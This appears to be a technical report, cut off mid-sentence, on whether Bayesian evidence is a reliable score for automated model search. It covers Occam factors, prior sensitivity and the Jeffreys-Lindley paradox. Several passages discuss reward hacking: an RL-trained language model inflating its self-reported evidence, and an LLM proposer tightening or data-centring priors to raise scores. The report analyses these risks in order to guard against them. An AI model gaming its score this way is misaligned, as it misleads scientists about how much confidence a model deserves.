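# Is Bayesian evidence a safe objective for automated scientific model search?

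## What Bayesian evidence is and why a search would maximise it

Bayesian evidence, or marginal likelihood, is the probability that a statistical model gives to the observed data after averaging over the values its unknown parameters might take. When statisticians compare two models of the same data, the one with higher evidence gains support relative to the other. For most of the method's history, people compared only a few models, each devised by hand. Computer programs now generate candidate scientific models by the thousand, score them, and use the scores to choose what to generate next. Many of these programs use the evidence, or an approximation to it, as the score. It is harder to judge whether the winner of such a search deserves belief than whether the better of two hand-made models does.

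### Models, priors and the averaging integral

In this setting, a model assigns a probability to every dataset an experiment could produce. Most models have parameters, which are numbers the model leaves unspecified. Jefferys and Berger (1992), in *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis*, use Galileo's law for a falling body, s = a + ut + ½gt², as an example. The law specifies the form of the motion, but the starting position a, the starting speed u and the acceleration g have to be measured.

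A search that rewarded only fit would keep adding terms to a model, because an extra term can never make the best fit worse. In 1608 Galileo released a ball from seven heights on a sloping plane and measured how far it flew. A quadratic law comes close to all seven distances. A sixth-degree polynomial matches all seven exactly but gives implausible distances for greater heights. A usable score therefore has to penalise flexibility somehow.

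The evidence does this by averaging. The parameter prior, p(θ|M), is the distribution that model M assigns to its parameters θ before anyone sees the data. The likelihood, p(D|θ,M), is the probability of the data D when the parameters have the particular values θ. The evidence weights the likelihood at each θ by the prior and adds up the results:

p(D|M) = ∫ p(D|θ,M) p(θ|M) dθ

Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, describe the evidence as the probability that a model would generate the observed dataset if its parameter values were drawn at random from the prior. For continuous measurements, it is a probability density. The prior is therefore as much a part of the model as the equation is. As David MacKay points out in *Bayesian Interpolation*, two models with the same equation but different parameter priors are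 different models, and their evidence can differ greatly.

Dividing one model's evidence by another's on the same data gives the Bayes factor. Opinions about the models themselves, held before the data arrive, enter separately as the model prior p(M). Bayes's theorem combines the two:

p(M₁|D) / p(M₂|D) = [p(D|M₁) / p(D|M₂)] × [p(M₁) / p(M₂)]

The left-hand side is the ratio of the models' posterior probabilities, which are their probabilities given the data. If all candidates have equal prior probabilities, ranking them by evidence is the same as ranking them by posterior probability. This is the basic reason for a search to maximise evidence.

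### Twenty tosses of a coin

Suppose 20 tosses give 12 heads. One model holds that the coin is fair. It has no parameters, and it gives any particular sequence of 20 tosses the probability (1/2)²⁰, or about 9.5 in ten million. The other model leaves the chance of heads, θ, open and puts a uniform prior on it, so that every value from 0 to 1 is equally plausible at the start. A sequence with k heads has likelihood θᵏ(1−θ)²⁰⁻ᵏ, and averaging that over the uniform prior gives

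∫₀¹ θᵏ(1−θ)²⁰⁻ᵏ dθ = k! (20−k)! / 21!

For k = 12 this is about 3.8 in ten million. The Bayes factor is 2.5 to 1 in favour of the fair coin, even though a coin with θ = 0.6 fits the tosses better.

Under the unknown-bias model, each of the 21 possible head counts, from 0 to 20, has the same probability, 1/21 or 4.8%. Under the fair-coin model, the probability is concentrated around 10 heads, so 12 heads has probability 12% and 16 heads has less than 0.5%. Each model's probabilities sum to one, so the more flexible unknown-bias model can assign more probability to lopsided counts only by assigning less to balanced ones. It puts a third of its probability on counts from 7 to 13, compared with 88% for the fair-coin model.

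With 16 heads, the result reverses, and the evidence favours the unknown-bias model by about 10 to 1. That model's evidence is the likelihood at the best-fitting θ multiplied by the Occam factor, which is the fraction of that likelihood that remains after averaging over θ.

| Heads in 20 | Best-fitting bias against fair coin, likelihood ratio | Occam factor | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.27 | 3.7 to 1 for the fair coin |
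| 12 | 1.5 | 0.26 | 2.5 to 1 for the fair coin |
| 14 | 5.2 | 0.25 | 1.3 to 1 for the unknown bias |
| 16 | 47 | 0.22 | 10 to 1 for the unknown bias |
| 20 | about 1,050,000 | 0.05 | about 50,000 to 1 for the unknown bias |

At 12 heads, the freedom to choose θ raises the best-fit likelihood by half, but the Occam factor then divides it by nearly four. At 16 heads, the divisor is slightly larger, but the likelihood rises 47-fold. MacKay shows that the Occam factor is roughly the width of the parameter's distribution after the data divided by its width before. For a bell-shaped distribution, the width is about 2.5 standard deviations. After 12 heads the standard deviation of θ is about 0.11, which gives an Occam factor of 0.27, against the exact 0.26. MacKay also suggests thinking of a flexible model as a collection of exclusive submodels, only one of which remains plausible after the data.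 Here the submodels are about four distinguishable coins, and the model had spread its probability over all of them.

The comparison is asymmetric, which matters when interpreting such scores. Twenty tosses can almost rule out the fair coin, but they can favour it by at most 3.7 to 1. The conclusion also depends on the model prior. If the coin came out of someone's pocket and the prior odds were 100 to 1 that it was fair, the odds would still be nearly 10 to 1 in favour of fairness after 16 heads.

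Because the probability of a large dataset is tiny, programs work with its natural logarithm, measured in nats. A lead of 1 nat is a ratio of about 2.7 to 1, so the 10-to-1 lead at 16 heads is 2.3 nats.

### The case that Jeffreys, MacKay and others made

The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys and the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch developed this way of comparing theories in papers between 1919 and 1923, and Jeffreys set it out at length in *Theory of Probability* (1939). J. B. S. Haldane reached similar ideas independently in 1932, according to Mattei's *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019). Alan Turing designed related tests for breaking Enigma codes during the Second World War.

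Wrinch and Jeffreys also proposed giving simpler laws a higher model prior, a rule they called the simplicity postulate. Jefferys and Berger object that this begs the question, since someone must first decide which law is simplest, and counting parameters does not settle that in general. Mattei points out that Bayesian comparison contains two versions of Occam's razor, the maxim that one should prefer the simpler of two adequate explanations. The first is an optional preference for simpler models in the model prior. The second is the Occam factor, which is part of the evidence even when the prior does not favour simpler models.

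MacKay made the second razor the centre of what became known as the evidence framework, crediting the physicists Stephen Gull and John Skilling with the approach, and his papers of the early 1990s brought it into machine learning. *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor* (MacKay, 2003) gives a textbook example of how strong the effect can be. The sequence −1, 3, 7, 11 fits both the rule "add 4" and a cubic formula with fractional coefficients, which continues −19.9, 1043.8. MacKay lets the first number and the step of the arithmetic rule be any whole numbers from −50 to 50, so the evidence for that rule is 1/101², or about 0.0001. With comparable ranges for the numerators and denominators of its fractions, the cubic rule's evidence is about 2.5 × 10⁻¹². The odds are forty million to one in favour of the arithmetic rule, although both rules reproduce the data perfectly and start with equal model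 priors. MacKay grants that the exact odds depend on the ranges chosen, but maintains that the arithmetic rule would be favoured regardless.

The statistician Andrew Gelman was wary of this talk of Occam factors. MacKay replied, in *David MacKay and Occam's Razor* (2011), that they did not really disagree. He thought people should use models "the size of a house" if they believe in them, and that an arbitrary bias towards small models is a mistake. He claimed only that proper Bayesian calculation produces the Occam effect by itself.

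Mercury's orbit is a good scientific example. From the 1840s astronomers knew that the point of the orbit closest to the sun was advancing by about 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newtonian theory could explain. They suggested an undiscovered planet, rings of matter near the sun, a slightly flattened sun, and an exponent in the law of gravitation slightly different from 2. Defenders of each suggestion could adjust some quantity in it to match the measurements. Einstein's general theory of relativity, announced in 1915, predicted a single value and had no quantity to adjust.

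Jefferys and Berger compare Einstein's theory with a "fudged Newtonian" theory, using figures from a 1921 paper by Charles Lane Poor, an opponent of relativity. The observed advance is 41.6, with a standard deviation of 2.0, and Einstein's theory predicts 42.9, which gives the observation a probability density of 0.16. For the Newtonian theory, they give the unknown advance a normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 50, because an effect as large as 100 would visibly have disturbed the orbits of Venus, Earth and Mars. The density under this theory is 0.0056, so the Bayes factor is 28.6 to 1 for Einstein. With its fudge factor set perfectly, the Newtonian theory would fit better than Einstein's, with a density of 0.20, but averaging over the prior lowers that density by a factor of about 35.

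The prior width of 50 looks arbitrary, and most of the result depends on it, so Jefferys and Berger tried every other width. The Bayes factor never drops below 27.76, because a narrow prior gives the observed value little probability and a wide one spreads its probability over many other values. They then dropped the assumption that the prior is normal. For any prior that is symmetric about zero and declines on either side, the odds remain at least 15 to 1, which is unusually robust for a Bayes factor. But the prior must be centred on zero. A Newtonian who had looked at the data and centred the prior on 41.6 could have avoided the penalty altogether.

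Early work also linked Bayesian evidence to prediction. MacKay (1992), in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, reported a good correlation between a neural network's evidence and its ability to generalise to new data, with the important qualification that the models were "well matched to a problem".

The evidence also has practical attractions for an automatic system. It uses all the data, without holding some back for testing, and it can compare models as different as a spline and a neural network on one scale. It is also the product of the probabilities a model gives each data point after seeing the earlier ones, so it has at least some connection with forecasting. Lotfi and colleagues, who are critical of many of its uses, note that programs can often follow its gradient to tune many settings at once, where cross-validation (repeatedly fitting to part of the data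 and testing on the rest) would take too much computation. *Bayesian model choice*, course notes from the University of Edinburgh, recommends it for fitting a handful of such settings and adds that overfitting is still possible.

### Propose, score, revise

MacKay drew scientific modelling as a loop in which researchers gather data, create models, fit each one, rank them, and then decide whether to collect more data or create more models. Bayes's theorem is used for the fitting and the ranking. "Bayes does not tell you how to invent models," he wrote, and for a long time people invented them.

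Automated model search gives that job to a program as well. A proposer generates candidates, a scorer computes each candidate's evidence or a substitute for it, and the proposer uses the scores to generate the next candidates. The cycle repeats until the computing budget runs out or the scores stop rising.

Some proposers work from a grammar, a set of rules for combining variables, constants and operations into legal formulas. *Probabilistic Regular Tree Priors for Scientific Symbolic Reasoning* (2023) attaches probabilities to such rules, so the grammar also serves as a model prior, and explores the formulas by random steps. The Bayesian machine scientist, a system by Roger Guimerà and colleagues, makes small edits to one formula at a time. *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data* (2022) explains that an edit may swap a plus for a times, add a term, or replace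 a whole block. The system then applies the Metropolis rule, which always accepts an improvement and sometimes accepts a worse formula. Its model prior favours formulas that resemble known science. *Incorporating Background Knowledge in Symbolic Regression using a Computer Algebra System* (2023) describes how Guimerà and colleagues fitted this prior to 4,080 mathematical expressions from Wikipedia.

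Genetic algorithms keep a population of formulas. *Symbolic Regression in Materials Science* (2019) describes a version in which the program measures each formula's fitness by comparing its output with the data, then recombines parts of formulas and selects among the offspring. Evidence can replace raw fit as the fitness measure, in the hope that the Occam factor will keep formulas from growing too large.

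Language models have widened the range of candidates most, because they can write a model as ordinary code and use knowledge of the subject from their training data. In *Automated Statistical Model Discovery with Language Models* (2024), one language model writes statistical programs, a second criticises the fitted results in prose, and the best programs become examples for the next round. The system scores fit by leave-one-out prediction. *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (2026) instead weights each proposed model by its evidence, which is the likelihood of the data with the parameters integrated out. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) also compares its candidates by evidence.

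The pressure is greatest when the score also trains the proposer. In *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026) gave a language model with four billion parameters small sets of coin-like data and had it write probabilistic programs. Each program is code that defines a statistical model, including its priors and how it scores data. The reward was the log evidence that each program reported, and reinforcement learning adjusted the language model to write more programs like the high scorers. Any such arrangement invites reward hacking, which is raising a reward without achieving the goal its designers intended.

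A search that keeps only the highest-scoring model also goes beyond what MacKay defended, since he explicitly said that comparing models does not imply choosing one.

### What "safe" means, and what the argument assumes

In this report, the evidence counts as a safe objective if it meets three conditions. First, a higher score reliably indicates a better explanation, one that captures more of the process behind the data and so holds up on new data. Second, this remains true when a strong search optimises the score. Third, scientists can trust the system's reported confidence, so about nine in ten of the models to which it gives a posterior probability of 90% should turn out right. "Safe" here refers only to the reliability of the conclusions, not to how people might use them. Such reliability is important to proposals such as the "Scientist AI" of Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025), which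 aims to make AI safer by designing it to explain the world instead of acting in it.

The argument that maximising evidence is safe in this sense needs six premises.

1. The prior states what the model claims. The Occam factor compares the data with what the parameter prior allowed, so the prior has to express a real view of which values are plausible. Jefferys and Berger took theirs from the orbits of other planets. In *Model Discovery Agent* the proposer declares the bounds for each parameter, and the prior is uniform between them.

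2. The models were fixed independently of the data. Astronomers had known about Mercury's anomaly for decades when Einstein published, but his theory had no parameter to adjust to it. A proposer that sees the scores writes every later candidate in the light of the data.

3. Evidence tracks predictive quality. MacKay found that it did so for well-matched networks. Lotfi and colleagues reply that the evidence measures how probable the data were under the prior, whereas a user usually wants to know how well the model will predict after it has learned from them.

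4. A good candidate is present, and evidence can single it out. Posterior model probabilities are relative to the list of candidates. If every model on the list is poor, Mattei warns, a probability close to one shows only that the winner is "less useless than the rest".

5. The reported score is a real probability. The comparison of the two coin models was fair because each spread a total probability of exactly one over the possible results. Code that a proposer writes for itself need not obey that rule.

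6. The score is computed accurately. The coin integral has an exact answer and most others do not. The Bayesian machine scientist relies on the Bayesian information criterion, a formula that approximates the evidence from the best fit and the number of parameters, while Karwowski and colleagues estimate it by random sampling, and in both cases the search climbs the estimate.

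## How the choice of prior changes the score

The first premise of the argument is that a model's parameter prior reflects a real view of which values are plausible. An example with one unknown parameter shows how much depends on this premise. Suppose a search compares versions of a formula with and without an extra constant term θ, using n measurements of θ, each with a normally distributed error of standard deviation σ. The simpler candidate sets θ to exactly zero, which statisticians call a point null hypothesis. The larger candidate, the alternative, gives θ a normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation τ.

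### The score for one extra term

The average of the measurements, x̄, carries all their information about θ. It typically misses the true θ by about σ/√n, the standard error. Under the null, then, x̄ has a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ²/n. Under the alternative, x̄ is the sum of a θ drawn from the prior and an independent error, so its variance is τ² + σ²/n. The Bayes factor is the ratio of the two densities at the x̄ that the experiment produced. Write z for the distance of x̄ from zero in standard errors, and r = nτ²/σ² for the prior variance divided by the squared standard error. The factor in favour of the alternative is then

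B = (1+r)^(−1/2) × exp[(z²/2) × r/(1+r)]

The exponential raises the score for a better fit. As r grows, it levels off at exp(z²/2), the likelihood ratio at the best-fitting θ, while the first term keeps falling regardless of the data.

Take z = 2.5, a result that a conventional test would call significant, with a p-value of 0.012. (The p-value is the probability, if the null is true, of a result at least this far from zero.)

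| Prior on θ under the alternative | r | Prior standard deviation, in standard errors | Bayes factor at z = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, centred on zero | 1 | 1 | 3.4 to 1 for the alternative |
| Normal, centred on zero | 5.25 | 2.3 | 5.5 to 1 for the alternative |
| Normal, centred on zero | 100 | 10 | 2.2 to 1 for the alternative |
| Normal, centred on zero | 511 | 22.6 | even |
| Normal, centred on zero | 10,000 | 100 | 4.4 to 1 for the null |
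| Normal, centred on zero | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 44 to 1 for the null |
| All probability on the estimate itself | – | 0 | 22.8 to 1 for the alternative |

A prior on the order of 1,000 standard errors wide is realistic. It arises when a program lets a coefficient range from −1,000 to 1,000, for lack of a better range, and the data determine the coefficient to within one unit.

The fitted model hardly changes between these rows. The updated estimate of θ is 2.48 standard errors at r = 100 and 2.50 at r = 1,000,000, with almost the same uncertainty. The two versions of the larger candidate will therefore make nearly identical predictions for new data, yet their evidence differs by a factor of almost 100.

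The stronger the data, the wider the prior must be to reverse the result. The evidence starts to favor the simpler model when the prior width τ reaches roughly exp(z²/2) standard errors, which is 90 at z = 3 and about 270,000 at z = 5. Even so, Cousins (2013), in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*, gives cases from particle physics in which the prior is wide enough to overturn a result of four standard errors.

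### More data or a wider prior

The ratio r = nτ²/σ² can grow because the sample grows while z stays the same, or because the prior widens while the data stay the same. The arithmetic is identical, and writers often conflate the two cases. Mattei describes the widening prior as the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox. The two cases have different consequences for a search.

Lindley (1957), in *A Statistical Paradox*, varied the sample size while holding the result at the edge of 5% significance (z = 1.96), so a standard test would reject the null equally firmly each time. He gave the null a prior probability of 50% and spread the other 50% uniformly over an interval. Each observation had an error of standard deviation 1. The null's posterior probability was 16% with ten observations, 50% with 300, and 85% with 10,000.

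*History and Nature of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (Wagenmakers and Ly, 2021) works through an example from the statistician Jack Good that makes this behaviour easier to accept. A bag holds ten balls, and the null is that five of them are white. Balls are drawn one at a time and replaced. Getting 120 white in 200 draws and getting 9,690 white in 19,000 draws both give a p-value of about 0.006. But the second sample is 51% white, and the closest alternative to five white balls is six, or 60%, so it would be perverse to conclude that the bag is not half white. In a large sample, a result 2.5 standard errors from zero is a very small effect, and most of the effects the alternative allowed were larger.

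The value of z also changes as real data accumulate. Robert (2013), in *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox*, points out that if θ differs from zero, z grows with the square root of n and the evidence comes to favor the alternative. Lindley's effect is therefore a disagreement between two ways of interpreting a borderline result, and it gives no reason to distrust evidence as a score.

The statistician Maurice Bartlett replied in the same journal within the year. Lindley had left out the length of the interval over which he spread the prior. Bartlett pointed out that this length multiplies the odds on the null and makes its posterior probability "much more arbitrary", in words that Cousins quotes. Lindley's figure of 85% at 10,000 observations holds for an interval of length 1. It becomes 98% if the interval is ten times longer and 37% if it is ten times shorter. The interval from 0 to 1 is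 a natural choice for a coin's chance of heads, but a rate constant or a coupling strength has no such limits, so someone has to choose them.

Bartlett's effect persists however much data is collected. In ordinary estimation, the prior's influence fades as observations accumulate. But in model comparison, once the prior is much wider than the standard error, making it ten times wider divides the alternative model's evidence by about ten, whether n is a hundred or a million. More data can still outweigh that factor.

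Jeffreys knew of the first effect two decades before Lindley and considered it correct. Wagenmakers and Ly trace it through 16 articles and two books that he published from 1935 to 1957. His interest began with a problem of model choice. In 1934 he wrote to the statistician Ronald Fisher about how to decide whether to keep the last term of a polynomial fitted to the travel times of earthquake waves. The usual rule was to keep the term if it exceeded some multiple of its standard error, but Jeffreys wanted a rule he could justify. He reasoned that the alternative allows a range of values, and if an analyst picks the one that fits best, "we must allow for the fact that it is a selected value". If θ could lie anywhere in a range of length m, an estimate would fall within one standard error s of zero by chance with probability 2s/m.

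It is less clear whether Jeffreys also saw the danger in very wide priors. Wagenmakers and Ly think he did, because he recommended different priors for testing and for estimation. Robert finds no clear statement of the difficulty in either Jeffreys's book or Lindley's paper.

Bartlett's effect can give a good model a low score on real data. Mattei predicts daily ozone levels in New York from wind speed, maximum temperature and solar radiation, comparing the eight linear models that include or omit each variable. One number, g, sets the width of the prior on the coefficients. When g is very large, the posterior probability that any of the three variables matters falls towards zero. Three standard rules for setting g automatically all give values well below that range.

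Many analysts choose very wide priors because they believe these are neutral. *Analogy making as the basis of statistical inference* (2025) calls it a common fallacy to think that a diffuse prior adequately represents a lack of knowledge. When models are compared, a very wide prior is a strong claim that θ is probably enormous, so any moderate estimate of θ counts against the model with that prior.

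### When the searcher chooses the prior

Whoever proposes the model could also choose τ after seeing the data, to maximise B. Setting the derivative of the logarithm of B to zero gives 1 + r = z², so at z = 2.5 the best choice is r = 5.25, which favours the alternative by 5.5 to 1. No normal prior centred on zero can give a higher figure for the same data, so a sceptic can treat it as a ceiling. Jefferys and Berger tried every prior width for the fudged Newtonian theory for the same purpose. But reporting 5.5 to 1 as though τ had been fixed in advance overstates the evidence for the alternative.

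A searcher who is also allowed to move the centre of the prior can raise the score further. Putting all the prior probability on the estimate gives exp(z²/2), or 22.8 to 1. The Occam factor is then exactly 1, because no prior probability was spread over values that the data ruled out. The evidence therefore equals the best-fit likelihood, which never penalises an extra term.

A tuned prior promotes a poor model by letting useless terms raise its evidence. A term is useless if its true θ is zero, in which case z² averages 1. Under a prior fixed beforehand at r = 100, such a term lowers the log evidence by 1.8 nats on average. Under a tuned prior, placed on the estimate, it raises the log evidence by half a nat on average and never lowers it. With ten independent useless terms and the same equation and data, the fixed priors put the larger model about 18 nats behind, while the tuned priors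 put it about 5 nats ahead, an evidence ratio of nearly 150 to 1.

In empirical Bayes, statisticians deliberately tune the prior to the data by choosing the settings that maximise the evidence. This often works well. Mattei defends the method as an approximation to a fully Bayesian treatment, which would place a prior on those settings, and cites good results in linear regression and in principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation in data. He adds that tuning the settings amounts to a model search over a continuous family, which is why success in these cases does not carry over to every case.

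The risk of overfitting depends on how many things the tuning can adjust. One width shared by a hundred coefficients can barely fit the noise in any of them, whereas a separate centre for each coefficient can fit all of it. Lotfi and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a Gaussian process, a flexible model that puts a prior directly on curves. When they let a small neural network set the prior's average curve and trained that network to maximise the evidence, the model overfitted and made confident, wrong predictions outside the range of the training data. The Occam factor did not prevent this because it does not depend on the average curve. The next section covers the extreme case, a prior that allows only the dataset already observed.

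### Priors with no total

The limit of a wide prior is a flat prior, which gives every real number the same density c. This prior is improper because its integral is infinite for any positive c, so no choice of c makes it a probability distribution. It can still be used for estimation, because the posterior is the likelihood times c divided by the integral of that product over all θ, and c cancels.

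If a flat prior has constant density c, then c cancels in the posterior but not in the evidence. The evidence for the alternative is c times the area under the likelihood curve, while the null has no free parameter and so no c. Their ratio, the Bayes factor, can therefore take any positive value, depending on c. Suppose the null value is zero and the estimate is 2.5 millimetres, with a standard error of 1 millimetre. An analyst who works in millimetres and sets c = 1 gets a Bayes factor of 57 to 1 for the alternative. One who works in metres and also sets c = 1 gets 17.5 to 1 for the null, because a density of 1 per metre is 0.001 per millimetre.

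Improper priors are safe in one case, when the parameter appears in every candidate, as the noise level or intercept of a regression often does. All the candidates then share the prior's arbitrary constant, which cancels in the ratios of their evidence. Mattei uses improper priors for those two parameters in the ozone example.

Model search runs into this problem constantly. In *Priors For Symbolic Regression*, Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2023) consider the search for a formula that fits a set of data. (This is Deaglan Bartlett, not the Bartlett of 1957.) They note that nobody has prior opinions about the constants in millions of machine-made formulas, so some automatic rule has to supply the priors. Putting "reasonable" bounds on a flat prior does not solve the problem, because the bounds multiply the evidence by a factor that depends on the number of parameters. Changing the bounds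 can therefore change the ranking of the formulas without changing any fitted parameter.

### Letting some of the data supply the prior

The standard repairs start from the fact that a flat prior usually becomes a proper distribution after a few observations. The simplest, the partial Bayes factor, has three steps:

1. Set aside a small training sample and update the flat prior on it. In the one-term problem a single measurement x₁ is enough, and it turns the flat prior into a normal distribution centred on x₁ with standard deviation σ.
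2. Use the result as the prior for the remaining data, and compute the evidence for those data only.
3. Divide one model's result by the other's. The unknown constant c appears in both the full integral and the training integral, so it has gone.

The score depends on which observations are in the training sample. In 1996, James Berger and Luis Pericchi proposed the intrinsic Bayes factor, which repeats the calculation for every possible training sample of a given size and averages the results. With 20 data points and training samples of three, that means 1,140 calculations for each candidate. Bartlett and colleagues note that it is unclear which kind of average to take, and Mattei warns that such methods work badly when there are few observations.

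Anthony O'Hagan's fractional Bayes factor (1995) avoids choosing a sample at all. It uses a fraction b of the information in every observation, by raising the whole likelihood to the power b. Each model receives the score

q(b) = ∫ p(D|θ) p(θ) dθ / ∫ p(D|θ)ᵇ p(θ) dθ

and the ratio of two such scores replaces the Bayes factor. An unknown constant in p(θ) appears above and below the line and cancels. O'Hagan suggested b = (log N)/N or b = 1/√N for N data points, and found the second more robust.

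For the one-term problem with a flat prior, the fractional Bayes factor is √b × exp[(1−b)z²/2]. This is the earlier formula for B with 1 + r = 1/b, so choosing b in this problem is equivalent to choosing the prior width in an ordinary Bayes factor. With 100 observations and z = 2.5, the factor favors the alternative by 5.3 to 1 for b = 1/√N, 4.2 to 1 for b = (log N)/N, and 2.2 to 1 for b = 1/N. Over this range, the choice of b does not change which model is favored, as a careless choice of prior width can.

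This repair uses the same data to help set the prior and to score the model, so the fractional score is no longer the probability that a model stated in advance assigned to the observations. The partial factor does better because it uses a true probability for the later data given the earlier data. A later section discusses the merits of this probability, called the conditional evidence, as a predictor.

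### What happened in symbolic regression

Bomarito, Leser and colleagues (2022), from NASA's Langley Research Center and the University of Utah, tested the fractional Bayes factor inside an evolutionary search in *Bayesian Model Selection for Reducing Bloat and Overfitting in Genetic Programming*. They wanted to prevent overfitting and "bloat", in which formulas keep growing for almost no gain in fit. They gave every constant an improper flat prior, which ruled out ordinary Bayes factors, and set the fraction b to 1/√N.

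Their data came from the curve y = 2 sin(x) + 3 with added noise. They limited the search to addition, subtraction and multiplication, so it could approximate the curve but not express it exactly. They chose this limit because it encourages a search to keep adding terms. For each of seven noise levels, they made 50 datasets of 20 points, then ran populations of 120 formulas for 1,000 generations.

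The four algorithms in the comparison each combine one of two scores with one of two survival rules. The scores are the fractional score and the root-mean-square error, which measures raw fit. Under the first rule, each parent formula is compared with its most similar offspring, and the better one always survives. Under the second, one of the two survives at random, with odds that depend on their scores. With the fractional score, a formula that scores twice as high as its rival survives two times in three.

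At a middling noise level, the searches driven by raw error kept adding parameters for all 1,000 generations, and their error on 1,000 fresh points fell at first and then rose. The searches driven by the fractional score settled on a number of parameters, their formulas became slightly simpler late in the run, and their error on fresh points did not drift upwards. They also produced simpler formulas when the data were noisier. The fractional score with the lottery gave the best predictions at every noise level except zero. Raw error did best on noise-free data, presumably because each extra term then brought the formula closer to the true curve.

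This is good evidence that an automatic rule can replace hand-made priors during a search, but the test was small, with one target curve and a narrow set of operations. It compared the fractional score only with raw error, so it doesn't show how that score compares with ordinary evidence under sensible proper priors. The search could change only the formulas, because a fixed rule set all the priors.

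Bartlett and colleagues had more mixed results. They scored every formula up to a set size on five noisy benchmark curves, so that any poor choice would be due to the score and not to an incomplete search. Two of their six scores used the fractional factor, together with a model prior learned from 161 scientific equations. Both nearly always picked the right formula for one sine curve, and both did well on a saturating exponential. But on a straight line, 1.57 + 2.43x, neither ranked the true formula first in any run. A score based on description length, which counts the information needed to transmit the formula and the data together, found it.

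They also ranked formulas for the expansion rate of the universe, using 1,590 supernova measurements. The description-length score had earlier ranked a constant times xˣ first, where x is one plus the redshift, although such expressions almost never appear in physics. The fractional scores removed that formula from the top. The new top formula was still "somewhat unappealing", but the Bayesian fractional score placed the standard cosmological equation in its top four.

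A formula that Bartlett and colleagues derive may explain part of this. With flat priors and b = 1/√N, the fractional score penalizes each parameter by about a quarter of log N, half the penalty in the Bayesian information criterion. For the 20 points in the NASA experiment, the penalty is 0.75 nats per parameter. It is the same whether the data determine a constant to six digits or barely constrain it. The ordinary Occam factor, which was one of the main reasons for wanting the evidence as a score, distinguishes between those two cases.

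### Defect or intended behaviour

Statisticians disagree about whether a good score should depend on the prior this much. Lotfi and colleagues name Andrew Gelman and the computer scientist Pedro Domingos among the critics who think it should not. The table above supports their objection, because a change in τ that doesn't affect the estimate or the predictions can move the score from 2 to 1 for one model to 44 to 1 for the other. If two versions of a model behave the same in use, a large difference in their scores looks like an artefact. Some critics go further and abandon Bayes factors in favour of estimation. The statistician José Bernardo, who favours a different kind of test, found Lindley's result "difficult to accept".

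Lotfi and colleagues criticise the evidence on other grounds, but they argue that it ought to change with the prior because it measures how probable the data were under that prior. Robert similarly argues that someone who is completely undecided about θ under the alternative has not stated an alternative that anyone could choose, and that it is coherent for the null to win. He accepts that readers may see the need for a realistic alternative as a strength or a weakness of the method.

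Jeffreys gave another defence, which Wagenmakers and Ly quote at length. If an analyst faces many problems of the same kind, the extra parameter is real in half of them, and its size across those problems follows the prior, then choosing the model with the higher evidence makes the fewest mistakes in total. Jeffreys did not claim that these conditions hold in practice, and he expected to revise his priors as experience accumulated.

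That defence also shows that the first premise requires the prior to be a claim that someone would stand by and could be wrong about. The score should depend on a prior of that kind, such as Jefferys and Berger's prior for the Newtonian theory. A software package's default width is not such a claim, nor is a range that somebody adjusted until the score improved. The critics are right about those priors, which an automated search produces in large numbers.

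### When a language model writes each prior

A language model that proposes candidates can also write a prior for each one, using information about the subject from its training text. For example, it may limit a certain type of reaction rate to a range between two powers of ten, or a survival probability to at most one. This could improve on a uniform rule such as the fractional factor, which doesn't use that information. At best, the model would write informed priors for thousands of candidates, as Jefferys and Berger did by hand for one.

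But the search can now also vary the prior. Suppose a formula has three constants, each with a uniform prior whose bounds the proposer chooses, as in *Model Discovery Agent*, and the data determine each constant separately. If one draft gives every constant a range of 200 standard errors and another gives a range of 20, the second draft's evidence is 1,000 times higher (6.9 nats in log evidence), even though the equation is identical. A worse equation can therefore outscore a better one if its bounds are tighter.

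This can happen without the proposer intending it. If the proposer has access to the data or earlier fits, it can centre the bounds on the estimates. Shrinking each range from 200 standard errors to 4, centred on the estimate, multiplies the evidence by about 48 per constant, which adds 11.6 nats to the log evidence for all three. Even if the proposer picks its bounds at random, the search will drift towards tight bounds around the right values, because drafts with those bounds score well and the search keeps them. When the score is also used to train the proposer, as in the experiment by Karwowski and colleagues, the proposer can learn to set such bounds routinely.

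A search could guard against this by setting the priors from a description of the variables and their units, before the proposer sees any measurements, and refusing later changes. It could also rescore the leading candidates with every prior several times wider and narrower, and disregard any lead that disappears. Neither safeguard is complete, because the language model's training data may include published estimates for a well-known dataset. If a model trained on any astronomy wrote a prior for the unexplained advance of Mercury's orbit, it would probably centre it near 43 arcseconds per century, even if its operators hid the observations.

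## How a large search overfits the evidence

The case for maximising the evidence also assumes that the candidate models do not depend on the data. A search that writes new models based on earlier scores breaks this assumption, and in extreme cases this can matter a great deal.

### A model that predicts exactly what happened

If we toss a fair coin 20 times and record the sequence, we can then write a model that gives that exact sequence probability one and every other sequence probability zero. This memorising model is a legitimate probability distribution, and its evidence is 1, the highest value possible for coin tosses. The fair-coin model gives the same sequence a probability of 1 in 2²⁰, so the evidence favours the memorising model by about a million to one, or 13.9 nats. The Occam factor does not penalise the memorising model, because it has no parameters to average over. Lotfi and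 colleagues point out that such a model even counts as "simple", since it can generate essentially one dataset.

The mistake is in the model prior. There are 2²⁰ possible sequences, hence 2²⁰ memorising models, and before the tosses nobody had a reason to prefer any of them. Suppose the fair coin gets half of the model prior and the memorising models share the other half equally. Each memorising model then starts at odds of 1 to 2²⁰ against the fair coin. The tosses rule out all but one memorising model and multiply its odds by 2²⁰, so the final odds are even. Any other sequence would also give even odds, because picking a memorising model at random and reading off its sequence is equivalent to tossing a fair coin 20 times.

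A search that ranks models by evidence alone leaves this step out, so it in effect gives a model written after the tosses the same prior probability as the fair-coin model.

### How often a wrong model wins by luck

Most wrong models are much less extreme than this, so it is useful to know how large a lead luck can produce. Suppose the data come from a true model with probabilities p(D), and someone has already written down a rival with probabilities q(D). The rival's Bayes factor is q(D)/p(D). Averaged over the datasets that the true model produces, it comes to

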